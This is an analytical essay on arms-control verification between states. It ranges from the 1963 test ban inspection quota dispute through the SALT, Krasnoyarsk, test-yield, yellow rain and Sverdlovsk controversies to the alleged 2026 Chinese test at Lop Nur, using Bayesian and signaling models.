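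In an April 1963 letter, reproduced in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963), President Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told Khrushchev that the gap between the Soviet figure of three inspections and the American figure of seven reflected "two different lines of reasoning". The American number was supposed to be based on seismology. In *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, Dean (1963), the chief US negotiator, reports telling the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, that the rule was one inspection for every five unidentified events. Kuznetsov rejected any such ratio and said that each country's own instruments were sufficient. Khrushchev had told Kennedy in January 1963 that inspection was "not necessary" and that he had offered two or three only to reach agreement, according to a note attached to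 Kennedy's *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963). Better seismic data could therefore lower the American number without giving Khrushchev a reason to raise his.

The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin* records the Soviet negotiator Nikolai Fedorenko's argument that the Americans could not have had a sound basis for their original quota if they were able to cut it in half. He had a point, since the figure of seven was partly a bargaining position. By Dean's rule, 75 unexplained events called for 15 inspections. Foster expected only 40 to 50 such events and thought intelligence might explain half of them, which would have called for four or five inspections.

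The American numbers are also hard to explain by distrust alone. Between 1960 and 1963, the Soviet Union broke a joint moratorium on testing and put missiles in Cuba, yet the number of inspections Washington demanded fell by almost two-thirds. Seismology had improved, and the Soviet Union turned out to have far fewer earthquakes that resembled explosions than American experts had expected.

Within Washington, the more suspicious people did set a higher standard of verification. McCone believed that Moscow could carry out a useful series of tests undetected if it spread them over several locations. In a letter that FAS reprinted, Senator Thomas Dodd complained that the administration offered only a probability of detecting such a series, and he wanted a "reasonably foolproof inspection system" inside the Soviet Union. Nobody could have built one in 1963, so in practice his standard ruled out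 a treaty.

The Soviet Union never offered more than three inspections, most likely because it feared espionage. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on their talks, the American ambassador in Moscow, Llewellyn Thompson, reported in July 1962 that Khrushchev was "obsessed" with the idea that the United States wanted to locate his missiles. Coe and Vaynman cite a secret American paper from 1963 that treated this as a real military concern, because inspectors might learn where to aim a first strike. Kennedy offered to accept security precautions while inspectors traveled to a site, but told Khrushchev he was not sure he fully understood why inspection caused such difficulty.

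Governments also asked for inspection for reasons unrelated to detection. In 1962, Britain proposed a treaty with fewer inspections than the American plan. Kennedy considered supporting it partly because he expected Moscow to refuse and take the blame, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. On July 15, 1963, Khrushchev withdrew his offer of two or three inspections. Ten days later, the American, British and Soviet governments initialed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty did not provide for inspectors, and underground testing continued.

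### France, Britain and the naval treaties

Between the world wars, France behaved much as the theory predicts. Coe and Vaynman found that it insisted on inspection in any agreement on land or air forces because it could not otherwise be sure that Germany remained militarily weaker. Outside observers had trouble judging either kind of force, because conscription gave a country trained men it could call up quickly and a factory that built airliners could switch to bombers.

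Britain agreed that limits on the German army needed inspection but resisted having inspectors at home. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that some British stocks of war material had fallen to a "dangerously low level", which was acceptable only as long as other countries did not know. The government worried mainly about what France, a friendly country, would learn. Britain had promised in the Locarno Treaty of 1925 to help defend France against a German attack, and inspectors might have revealed that it could not. Britain therefore had reason to refuse inspection even if it had trusted every other party to comply. The United States had the more conventional fear that Japanese inspectors would learn too much about American defenses in the Philippines.

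The same powers nonetheless limited their large warships in the Washington and London naval treaties without any inspection. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and the Admiralty was confident that it would hear of any new one. It knew that small excesses in tonnage might escape notice, as the *Bismarck*'s later did, but thought they hardly mattered. Coe and Vaynman found little support in British and American records for another possible explanation, that governments chose to limit warships because they considered them offensive weapons. Each country tended to describe the weapons it relied on most as defensive.

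The United States and Japan distrusted each other and still signed a treaty on battleships without inspectors, so the absence of inspection is poor evidence of trust. A government asks for inspectors when its own sources are less likely to detect a violation than it wants. Even a suspicious government could learn most of what it wanted to know about battleships from spies and newspapers.

### What the superpowers could watch unaided

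Most Cold War agreements between the superpowers followed the naval pattern. Coe and Vaynman found that these agreements generally covered only arms that each side could monitor on its own. In the negotiations, the United States usually asked for more inspection and the Soviet Union usually refused, as in 1963.

Coe and Vaynman test their explanation by comparing two similar negotiations. In 1964, the United States proposed to freeze missiles, bombers and missile defenses at their existing levels, with extensive inspections. Moscow refused. American officials had privately concluded that they did not want Soviet inspectors in their own plants either, and that they could not verify a freeze without inspectors. By the time of SALT I, Washington could rely on satellites, so it dropped its demand for inspection.

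Better satellites made SALT I easier to verify, but comparing it with the 1964 freeze proposal can't isolate their effect. The freeze would have left the Soviet Union with fewer weapons than the United States, which gave Moscow another reason to refuse. Relations had also improved by 1972, so Washington may have been willing to accept a somewhat lower chance of detecting violations.

The usual positions on inspection sometimes shifted depending on what inspectors were likely to see. In 1959, Moscow accepted inspections in Antarctica, where it had few secrets to protect. During the freeze talks, it even proposed inspecting declared missiles and the factories that made them. In 1984, the office of the US defense secretary wanted a chemical weapons ban to give inspectors access to every military or government-owned facility. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the State Department and the intelligence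 agencies objected that the United States should not propose terms it could not accept itself.

American policy on biological weapons is the hardest case for the theory. The United States had strong reason to want inspectors in Russia, because it had discovered an enormous Soviet program that violated the Biological Weapons Convention and was still unsure in the 1990s whether all of it was gone. But in 1991 it opposed stronger monitoring, primarily to protect its own biodefense program, according to a history that Coe and Vaynman cite.

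### When a government becomes less sure of its rival

Individual cases like these do not show whether beliefs about a rival affect inspection more generally. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* examines this question using a collection of agreements, which it classifies by how the parties learn about each other's compliance, from reports that each government writes about itself to on-site inspection. Its statistical models compare pairs of states, including pairs that reached no agreement, to test whether agreements became more likely after political upheaval in one of the countries. The book's measures of upheaval include changes of leader or cabinet, demonstrations, riots and strikes.

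In Vaynman's usage, a government is most uncertain when it sees a 50 percent chance that its rival has strong incentives to cheat, and fairly certain when it puts the chance at 10 or 90 percent. Upheaval in the rival state moves either estimate toward 50 percent, because a new leader may change the old policy or continue it. The government's uncertainty can rise even if it doesn't believe that the new leader is better than the last one.

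Vaynman's two paths to agreement, hedging and risking, start from opposite ends of this scale. A government that hedges used to trust informal restraint, since monitoring has drawbacks, and now adds only light measures such as notifications. A government that takes a risk used to expect cheating, and it wants intensive monitoring in case its rival does cheat.

More distrust leads to more monitoring on the hedging path. On the risking path, the most distrustful governments have no treaty, and intensive inspection appears only when their distrust eases a little. This matches the earlier calculation, in which a government that was sure enough it faced an undeterred opportunist would not sign at any detection probability.

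The book's case studies include both hedging and risk-taking. India and Pakistan hedged in the 1999 Lahore Declaration, after relations had improved modestly for several years and both countries had changed governments. Egypt and Israel took a risk with their 1979 peace treaty, after food riots in Egypt and an election that brought Menachem Begin to power in Israel. Vaynman also explains the INF Treaty as a risk, taken while Reagan's advisers were still arguing over what Gorbachev intended. The fourth case, the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, is a bargain between unequal powers.

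In the 2014 dissertation that preceded the book, Vaynman tested the argument on agreements from 1816 to 2007. After controlling for other influences, leadership changes and public unrest made an agreement more likely. Their effect on monitoring depended on the states' prior relationship, consistent with the argument's two paths.

Upheaval doesn't reliably produce a deal. After mass protests broke out in Iran in 2009, a proposed nuclear fuel exchange still fell through. Upheaval can also change what the rival wants, not just what others believe about it. Gorbachev was far more willing than his predecessors to admit inspectors, so American uncertainty can explain only part of the INF Treaty. Beliefs are much harder to measure across two centuries than in the minutes of a single meeting, and two states' past relations are only a rough guide to what their leaders thought.

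### The agreements that nobody signed

The theory explains what people ask of a rival much better than what governments will accept on their own territory. France demanded inspection of Germany, and Washington demanded it of Moscow. According to Coe and Vaynman, American hawks and doves split because they disagreed about how likely Soviet cheating was and how much it would matter. But Britain in the 1930s, Khrushchev in 1963 and the United States in 1991 all had something at home to hide from inspectors, for reasons that had little to do with whether they expected the other side to cheat.

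Most of the evidence also comes from agreements that governments signed, or at least negotiated seriously enough to leave a record. This leaves out some of the cases where distrust was strongest. A list of treaties includes the 1963 test ban, which had no inspectors, but not the treaty that failed because the two sides couldn't agree on whether to allow three inspections or seven. Someone who studied only the list might conclude that two bitter rivals cared little about inspection.

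Rivals that never opened talks are even harder to study. Coe and Vaynman examine several failed negotiations, and Vaynman's statistics include pairs of states without agreements. But the absence of an agreement doesn't show why there was none. One government may have thought no amount of inspection would be enough, another may have feared what inspectors would find, and a third may have wanted the weapons.

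## How beliefs decided the reading of ambiguous evidence

Once a treaty is in force, a government's belief about its rival also affects how it interprets the evidence. Some of this influence is reasonable. Two analysts who see the same alarm and agree on how reliable the monitors are should still reach different conclusions if one was more suspicious to begin with.

### One alarm, two conclusions

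Under Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, two analysts who start with different beliefs about a rival should draw different conclusions from the same alarm. Suppose monitoring has a detection probability of 0.75 and a false alarm rate of 0.05, and one analyst thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the rival is cheating. In 10,000 such cases, the rival would be cheating in 500, and monitors would raise 375 genuine alarms. The rival would be innocent in the other 9,500, and monitors would raise 475 false alarms. Since 375 of the 850 alarms are genuine, the analyst should put the chance of cheating at about 44 percent after an alarm. A colleague who started at 50 percent should move to about 94 percent.

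After one alarm, the trusting analyst still thinks the rival is probably innocent and the suspicious analyst is nearly sure it is guilty, yet neither has made a mistake. A second, independent alarm would raise their estimates of the probability of guilt to 92 percent and over 99 percent, respectively. People who agree on how reliable the monitors are should therefore reach similar conclusions if evidence keeps arriving, but a treaty dispute may depend on a single alarm.

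Clean inspections can divide people too. With the same monitors, one clean inspection should lower an analyst's estimate of the chance of a violation from 50 percent to about 21 percent. A second analyst who also starts at 50 percent but thinks inspectors find hidden violations only 20 percent of the time should drop only to about 46 percent, and would need eight clean inspections to become as confident as the first analyst was after one. That number assumes each inspection has a fresh chance of finding the violation, which isn't true if the rival has hidden it somewhere inspectors never go. The analysts disagree more about the monitors than about the rival, and a government could partly settle the disagreement by having its own people try to hide things from its inspectors.

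Bias is a different problem because it changes what counts as evidence. Suppose a suspicious analyst takes any large building in a blurred photograph for a missile plant. The analyst catches 90 percent of real plants but also flags 30 percent of innocent sites. Such an alarm should raise the analyst's confidence from 50 percent to 75 percent. If the analyst gives it the same weight as an alarm from the more careful monitors, that confidence will reach 94 percent, because the analyst has counted the suspicion twice, once in reading the photograph and again in deciding what it proves. A trusting analyst can make the opposite mistake by explaining away each alarm and then citing the lack of confirmed alarms as proof of good behavior.

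In SIPRI's 1985 book, Krass wrote that states, like individuals, tend to use evidence to reinforce their existing attitudes. Psychologists have also studied this habit in experiments. It is hard to identify from the outside because an analyst who starts with a strong suspicion and updates correctly may end up as suspicious as a biased one. It helps to check whether a government would accept the same evidence against itself.

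### The SALT compliance record

The Reagan administration condemned the SALT compliance record that Nixon, Ford and Carter had accepted. Krass believed that only the politics had changed, not the evidence. Many of the disputes did date from the 1970s, and in 1978 the Heritage Foundation reviewed them one by one, along with the State Department's answers.

In 1973, American intelligence discovered that the Soviet Union was building about 150 new silos in its missile fields. SALT I prohibited new missile silos. Moscow said these were launch control centers, although they had the cylindrical shape, blow-away doors and suspension equipment of a missile silo. Washington closed the matter in 1977, after concluding that the Soviet Union was using them for launch control. The Heritage Foundation accepted that Moscow was unlikely to have risked installing 150 illegal missiles where the United States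 was bound to notice them. But it asked whether the old control centers were still in use, because if they were, the new silos might be available for something else.

Another dispute concerned old launchers that the Soviet Union had to dismantle as it put new missile submarines into service. By 1976 it was late in dismantling 41 of them. Soviet officials admitted this before the Americans complained, promised to finish by June, and agreed that no more missile submarines would begin sea trials until the work was done. The State Department reported that they kept these promises, apart from minor procedural discrepancies. The voluntary admission made the Soviet Union look like a security-seeker that had fallen behind schedule. Heritage concentrated on the discrepancies, which it took as a sign that Moscow would exploit any relaxation of American surveillance.

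The most consequential dispute was about the SS-19 missile. SALT I barred the Soviet Union from replacing "light" missiles with "heavy" ones, but the two sides never agreed on what counted as heavy. The United States announced its own definition, which covered any missile significantly larger than the biggest light missile then in service. That missile had a volume of 69 cubic meters, and its replacement, the SS-19, had about 100. The State Department said the replacement was not a violation, because Soviet negotiators had made clear all along that they rejected the American definition. Heritage agreed that the SS-19 broke only the spirit of the agreement, but thought even that revealed a good deal about Soviet intentions. Negotiators later wrote an agreed definition into the draft of SALT II.

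Part of the difficulty is that people use the word "violation" for very different things. SIPRI's *Technology and politics*, another chapter of Krass's book, lists six, from deliberate cheating for military advantage to innocent activity that monitors misread. The four in between are breaches of a treaty's spirit, negligence, actions that hamper verification, and disputes over wording, such as the one about the SS-19. The example of negligence came to light in 1975, when CIA researchers were found to have kept samples of biological toxins that President Nixon had ordered destroyed.

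The Soviet practice of encrypting radio signals from missile tests is a clear example of evidence that fits both models. These signals, known as telemetry, helped the United States measure missiles that SALT II limited and estimate their accuracy, which the treaty did not limit. SALT II permitted encryption unless it impeded verification. Reagan's officials charged that Soviet encryption did impede it, and they suspected the Soviet Union of hiding a second new type of missile when the treaty allowed only one. Krass replied that encryption was a remarkably clumsy way to hide a violation, since everyone could see it was being used. By his account, the Soviet Union began encrypting the signals after its spies learned how much American satellites could intercept, so it may simply have been protecting military secrets.

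When the Americans complained, Soviet representatives asked which data they needed. The Americans were reluctant to answer, because a full answer would have revealed how they collected and analyzed the signals. Each side kept a secret for reasons the other could easily find suspicious. The 1991 START treaty finally dealt with the problem by generally banning encryption and requiring both sides to exchange recordings of their missile tests.

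Krass went too far in saying that the evidence hadn't changed. By 1984, Reagan's officials could also point to the SS-25, which they considered the forbidden second new missile, and to the radar near Krasnoyarsk. The American physicist David Hafemeister notes in *Presidential Report to the Congress* that these were the most clear-cut violations in an official review of March 1993. The officials' harsher verdict in the 1980s therefore rested partly on new facts, though they also treated old disputes about wording as evidence of bad faith.

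### The radar near Krasnoyarsk

American satellites found the radar under construction in 1983. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward, because a large radar deep in the interior could also help direct missile defenses. The Soviet radar stood hundreds of miles from the nearest border and faced northeast across Siberia. Moscow said it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted.

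The Reagan administration called the Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk a violation of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and feared that it was part of a nationwide missile defense. Three members of Congress who visited the unfinished site in 1987 came away doubting that it could direct such a defense. In October 1989, the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet legislature that the radar did violate the treaty, and the government agreed to dismantle it.

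So the administration was right about the violation, and the Soviet explanation was false, but the administration was probably wrong about the radar's purpose. Later Soviet accounts indicate that the military wanted to fill a gap in its early warning of missile attack, and chose Krasnoyarsk because building farther north would have been much more expensive. Hafemeister judges that the radar had no military significance for shooting down American missiles.

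This case fits both models. A frightened state wants early warning, as the spiral model would predict. But the Soviet government also broke a treaty to save money and then lied about it for six years, which fits the deterrence model's account of how a rival treats its promises. An American could reasonably have tolerated the radar and still distrusted the next Soviet explanation.

### How large were the Soviet tests?

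The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The United States did not ratify it until 1990, but both governments said they were observing the limit. Seismometers around the world could easily detect explosions near that limit, so the only question was how large they were.

In *The Politics of Verification: Limiting the Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1993), Gregory van der Vink and Christopher Paine explain how analysts estimated the yields of Soviet nuclear tests. Analysts measured the seismic waves from an explosion, averaged the results into a magnitude, and converted the magnitude into a yield with a formula based on American tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. The hot rock beneath Nevada absorbs far more of the seismic energy than the colder rock beneath the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, so an explosion in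 Kazakhstan produces stronger signals than an equal one in Nevada. Analysts who don't correct for this difference will overestimate Soviet yields.

The error can be large. In 1965, the United States set off an 80-kiloton explosion on an Alaskan island, and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons. Even a correction that is slightly too small matters, because magnitudes are logarithmic. If a tenfold increase in yield adds 0.75 to the magnitude, a correction that is 0.2 too small makes a legal test of 100 kilotons look like an illegal one of about 185.

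In January 1984, Reagan reported to Congress that the evidence was ambiguous but that several Soviet tests were "likely" violations. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) treated the violations as established and cited the treaty as a reason not to sign agreements before obtaining ironclad verification. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, blamed the charges on a failure to allow properly for geology.

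Random error explained most of the apparent violations that remained after a good correction. If a state sets off many explosions at exactly the 150-kiloton limit, about half the measurements will come out above it. By the late 1980s, around 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had best estimates over the limit, depending on the method. When analysts applied the same methods to American tests, about as many came out over the limit. The evidence against the Soviet Union was therefore no stronger than the evidence against the United States, which Moscow did accuse of exceeding the limit.

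Hafemeister, the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing in 1987, recalls that the agencies split three to three that year over whether the Soviet Union had probably violated the treaty. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the office of the defense secretary thought it had. The State Department, the Energy Department and the CIA disagreed. Reagan broke the tie in favor of finding a probable violation.

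In 1988, Soviet officials let an American team measure an explosion at the test site in Kazakhstan. The team lowered a cable into a hole near the bomb and estimated the yield from how fast the shock wave crushed the cable. The results supported the larger correction that geophysicists Jack Evernden and Lynn Sykes had been recommending. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, the two presidents signed new verification protocols on June 1, 1990. George H. W. Bush's administration dropped the charge that year.

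Hafemeister believes that the 1987 decision was political and meant to relieve pressure on the United States to accept Gorbachev's call for a complete test ban. Van der Vink and Paine similarly accuse opponents of a ban of misrepresenting the uncertainties. *Lies that stopped a test ban*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, went further, asserting that the accusations "were known to be false when first made". That is hard to believe of everyone involved, since three agencies with access to the classified data found a violation probable. But the government had known about the geological problem for nearly two decades when it made the charge. Whether its officials were insincere or merely too ready to believe the worst, they preferred a correction that made the Soviet Union look guilty.

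### Yellow rain and anthrax

American officials also accused the Soviet Union of violating the ban on biological and toxin weapons, in two cases that began with reports of sick people.

In September 1981, Secretary of State Alexander Haig accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using fungal toxins as weapons in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan. Hmong refugees from Laos had described aircraft releasing a yellow substance, after which people fell ill and died. Haig's physical evidence was a leaf and stem from Cambodia on which an American laboratory had found the toxins. For someone who already believed that Moscow would use any weapon it could get away with, the refugees' stories and the laboratory result supported each other.

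Other scientists found that the yellow spots were mostly pollen. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, and several colleagues proposed that the spots were the droppings of wild honeybees, which sometimes defecate together in flight. In 1984 the team watched this happen in Thailand. British and American government laboratories tested many more samples and failed to confirm the toxins. When American investigators interviewed refugees again, much of the testimony did not hold up. The United States has never withdrawn the charge, and a few researchers still defend it, but nobody has produced a weapon, a document or a confession to support it.

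In April 1979, anthrax began to kill people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city with a military microbiology laboratory. More than 60 died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected that the laboratory had accidentally released spores into the air, which would mean that it was working with large quantities of anthrax despite the Biological Weapons Convention. Washington raised the matter publicly in March 1980.

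Anthrax does occur in livestock in the region, and Meselson was among the Western scientists who found the meat story plausible in the 1980s. In 1992, Boris Yeltsin, by then president of Russia, acknowledged that the military had caused the outbreak. Meselson then led a team that went to the city, interviewed victims' families and mapped where each victim had been. The team published its results in *Science* in 1994. Most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the laboratory, the direction the wind had blown on April 2, 1979, and animals had died farther along the same line. Local pathologists had also kept tissue samples, which showed that the victims had inhaled the spores.

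The suspicious officials were right about Sverdlovsk and about the larger Soviet biological weapons program, which was secret and employed tens of thousands of people. In 1985, Krass listed yellow rain and the disputed test yields as likely examples of misread evidence, and both judgments have held up well. But he also considered it "almost inconceivable" that a state could hide a violation large enough to bring a significant military advantage. He was thinking mainly of nuclear missiles, and he may have been right about them. Biological weapons work is easier to hide because it can take place in ordinary-looking laboratories and drug factories.

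### What settled the disputes

In the table, a suspicious reading is that the evidence was a sign of Soviet cheating, and a trusting reading is that it had an innocent explanation.

| Dispute | Reading that held up | Evidence that decided it | Time from charge or discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 extra silos | Trusting | Intelligence on how the Soviet Union used them, and private talks | About 4 years |
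| Krasnoyarsk radar | Suspicious about the violation, more trusting about its purpose | Soviet admission | About 6 years |
| Test yields | Trusting | American measurements at the test site | About 6 years |
| Yellow rain | Trusting, with some dissent | Laboratory tests and fieldwork | Never formally settled |
| Sverdlovsk | Suspicious | Russian admission, then interviews and medical evidence from the city | About 12 years |

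Neither side did well enough to justify using its assumptions as a general rule. The suspicious reading did best where the Soviet government had a false cover story, and worst where the case depended on difficult measurements, such as seismic corrections and traces of toxin. This pattern may be a coincidence, because there are only five disputes and they are famous partly because they were hard. The list also omits violations that nobody suspected and questions that the two governments resolved quietly.

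More satellite images would not have settled most of these disputes. At Krasnoyarsk, satellites showed where the radar was and which way it faced, but not what Soviet planners wanted it for. The measurements in Kazakhstan, the admission about the radar and the investigation at Sverdlovsk all required a more open government in Moscow. By then relations had improved so much that the answers mattered less than they would have a few years earlier.

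Political change in Eastern Europe also exposed missile transfers that American intelligence had missed. In early 1990, East Germany announced that it was scrapping its SS-23 missiles, a type that the INF Treaty required the Soviet Union to eliminate. Moscow had supplied 72 of them to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria, and said it had done so before the treaty took effect. The United States concluded that Moscow had negotiated in bad faith and had probably violated the treaty. Hafemeister is more forgiving because American negotiators had not asked about such transfers. They had avoided the subject partly because the United States had a similar arrangement with West Germany.

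Defectors can provide information that satellites cannot. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist in the Soviet biological program, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the program's enormous scale three years before Yeltsin acknowledged it. But witnesses can be wrong, as the refugees were about yellow rain, or lie, as an Iraqi defector did about mobile weapons laboratories before the 2003 invasion. A government that already believes the accusation is less able to tell accurate testimony from false. Physical access provides better evidence because skeptics can take their own samples and repeat the measurements.

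### A test at Lop Nur?

The newest dispute of this kind is between the United States and China. On February 6, 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that "China conducted one such yield producing nuclear test on June 22 of 2020," according to *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*. He also said that China had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons and had hidden its testing by decoupling, which means setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity to muffle the seismic waves. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) describes this as the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations under the 1996 Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty.

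The CTBTO (2026), which runs the treaty's global monitoring network, replied the same day that it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time. It added that the network can detect nuclear tests of about 500 tons or more. On February 11, China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, cited this statement as proof that the charge was "completely groundless". He accused the United States of inventing a pretext to resume its own tests (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *China's Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna*, 2026).

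Washington released more details on February 17, when Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw said that a station in Kazakhstan, about 450 miles from the Lop Nur test site, had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event. He saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but "a singular explosion", according to OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026). The Vienna research center VCDNP (2026) identifies the station as Makanchi.

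That same day, the CTBTO said its network had detected two very small events, 12 seconds apart, at 9:18 a.m. Universal Time on June 22. It estimated that they occurred roughly 60 kilometers apart, although such estimates are imprecise for weak signals. Both events were far below the 500-ton level, and the organization said it could not confidently determine their cause from these data alone.

Independent analysts have not settled the matter either. NORSAR, a Norwegian institute that monitors nuclear tests, found that the signal had strong compressional waves relative to its shear waves, which can indicate an explosion. Its head of seismology, Ben Dando, said in NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* that the signal was weak, came from a single station and could still have been natural. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test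 at Lop Nur* found no conclusive evidence for or against the charge.

Li's inference from the monitoring network was weak. Liang cites a 2012 estimate by the US National Academies that a cavity in hard rock could reduce a test's apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40. A 400-ton explosion would then look like one of 10 to 20 tons. The network would probably fail to identify such a test, so that failure is only slight evidence that no test took place. The evidence might be stronger at Lop Nur, where seismologists can compare new signals with recordings of earlier Chinese tests. Liang quotes another estimate that this method might reveal explosions of a few tons or less.

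Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, searched the network's data again with a similar technique, using past seismic events in the region as templates. The search covered three days and found 30 events, 12 of them on June 22. Most occurred at times of day that suggested mining or other industry. Analysts have not yet reviewed these automatic detections. Kitov does not rule out a hidden test, and calculates that a cavity about 20 meters in radius could muffle an explosion of roughly one kiloton. However, radioactive gas might escape through cracks in hard rock and reveal the test.

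When evidence is this thin, conclusions depend mostly on prior beliefs. Suppose the signal at Makanchi is five times as likely if China tested a bomb as if it did not. This ratio is only illustrative, since nobody has published an agreed figure. Someone who had put the chance of a test that day at 1 percent should now put it at about 5 percent, while someone who had put it at 30 percent should now put it at about 68 percent. American officials had reasons to start with a high estimate, because China was expanding its arsenal quickly and the State Department had expressed concern about activity at Lop Nur in 2019. *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), from the Polish research institute PISM, noted that no other government had confirmed the charge but that it fit earlier speculation by outside experts. An analyst who had already raised their estimate because of that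 speculation should not count the fit again as confirmation.

Chinese officials had their own reasons for suspicion. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would resume nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, and DiNanno mentioned this immediately before making the charge. An official in Beijing who considered the United States an opportunist would expect it to allege a Chinese test to justify its own. The timing is consistent with a pretext, but also with American officials believing the intelligence and wanting to explain the president's decision.

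On September 30, 2026, the United States set off chemical explosives underground to improve its ability to detect low-yield nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026). Inspectors at Lop Nur could look for a cavity and radioactive debris, which would be much better evidence than a faint signal from 450 miles away. The test ban treaty provides for such inspections only once it enters into force, which requires nine more ratifications, including those of the United States and China.

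## Whether accepting intrusive inspection shows benign intent

A government can learn something about a rival's intent from whether the rival agrees to inspection. Opening missile plants to inspectors suggests that the rival has nothing to hide, and Soviet behavior in 1986 and 1987 gives some support to this inference. Refusal may suggest guilt, but a government that treats it as proof can be badly wrong, as Iraq's obstruction of inspectors before the 2003 war shows.

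### What acceptance costs each kind of state

Accepting inspection can be a costly signal, meaning an act that reveals a state's intentions because a state with other intentions would lose too much by doing it. Inspection takes away an opportunist's chance to cheat, which may be the main thing it wanted from the treaty. A security-seeker that trusts its partner has no plan to cheat, so it risks only the unrelated secrets that inspectors might learn. If it can tolerate losing those secrets, it will accept inspection that many opportunists would refuse.

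Suppose that 90 percent of security-seekers and 30 percent of opportunists would accept a certain inspection plan, and that a government sees an even chance that its rival is an opportunist. Out of 100 states of each kind, 90 security-seekers and 30 opportunists would accept. Since 30 of those 120 are opportunists, acceptance should lower the government's estimate of the chance that its rival is an opportunist from 50 to 25 percent. Ten security-seekers and 70 opportunists would refuse, so refusal should raise the estimate to about 88 percent.

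If a government unsure of its rival has the payoffs used earlier, and an opportunist's deterrence threshold is 0.99, the rival's acceptance of inspection lowers the required detection probability from about 0.95 to 0.74. If the rival refuses, the government would need a detection probability of 0.99 and would have to reach it without inspectors.

Acceptance therefore seems both to lower the verification requirement and to raise the chance of detection by bringing in inspectors. But the 30 percent of opportunists that accept are probably the ones with the best hiding places. Inspectors are less likely to catch them than to catch opportunists in general, so a government that relies on the average detection rate will be too confident.

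Accepting an easy inspection plan reveals little about a rival's intent. If inspectors could visit only plants that the rival had chosen to declare, perhaps 85 percent of opportunists would accept. Acceptance would then lower the estimated probability that the rival is an opportunist only from 50 to about 49 percent.

### How large the first step should be

Kydd (2000) showed in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* that two trustworthy states can reassure each other with such signals if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation. There is good reason to expect this, because both kinds of state suffer if they cooperate and are exploited, but only an untrustworthy state also gives up the gains from exploiting the other side.

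In his 2005 book, Kydd applied the idea to two states that deal with each other first over a smaller issue and then over a larger one. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, give a version with simple payoffs. A security-seeker gets 2 if both sides cooperate and 1 if it exploits a cooperative partner. For an opportunist, these two payoffs are reversed. Either kind of state gets −1 if it cooperates and the other side exploits it, and 0 if neither cooperates. The first-round payoffs are the same numbers multiplied by the importance of the first issue relative to the second.

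Suppose each state sees only a one in three chance that the other is a security-seeker. If they dealt with each other just once, neither would dare to cooperate. With two rounds, the result depends on the size of the first issue:

- If it is less than two-thirds as important as the second, an opportunist may cooperate at first in order to exploit its partner later, so early cooperation proves little.
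- If it is more than twice as important, even a security-seeker won't take the risk.
- In between, only security-seekers cooperate in the first round, and those that find each other can safely cooperate in the second.

With these payoffs, if t, the initial chance that the other state is a security-seeker, is below one-half, the first step works when the first issue is between 2t and 2t/(1 − 2t) times as important as the second. Some suitable step always exists, which is why Kydd concluded that security-seekers can cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". But the range shrinks quickly as trust falls. When t is 0.1, the first issue must be between 20 and 25 percent as important as the second, and a real government could hardly measure its rival's stakes that precisely. Yoder and Haynes also tested the model on 321 laboratory subjects, who responded to signals in the direction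 Kydd predicted but less strongly.

Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argued that a step large enough to persuade a suspicious rival will often leave a state that wants only security dangerously exposed. He thought this was true even when defensive weapons are easy to recognize and have the advantage over offensive ones, which is when other scholars had expected reassurance to be easiest. When defense has the advantage, aggressors buy defensive weapons too, so a state has to make very large concessions to stand out from them. He concluded that a state can reveal its motives safely only when offensive and defensive weapons differ and neither has the advantage.

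Montgomery was writing about changes in military forces, whereas a state can accept inspection and keep all the weapons the treaty allows. The danger is that inspectors may see other things too, which is the transparency-security trade-off again. But negotiators can sometimes reduce that danger without making it easier to cheat, for example by giving inspectors an instrument that detects only the forbidden item. This makes accepting inspection less risky for a security-seeker but not for an opportunist. A state that reassures its rival by scrapping tanks has no similar way to protect itself.

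### Four inspectors for 48 hours

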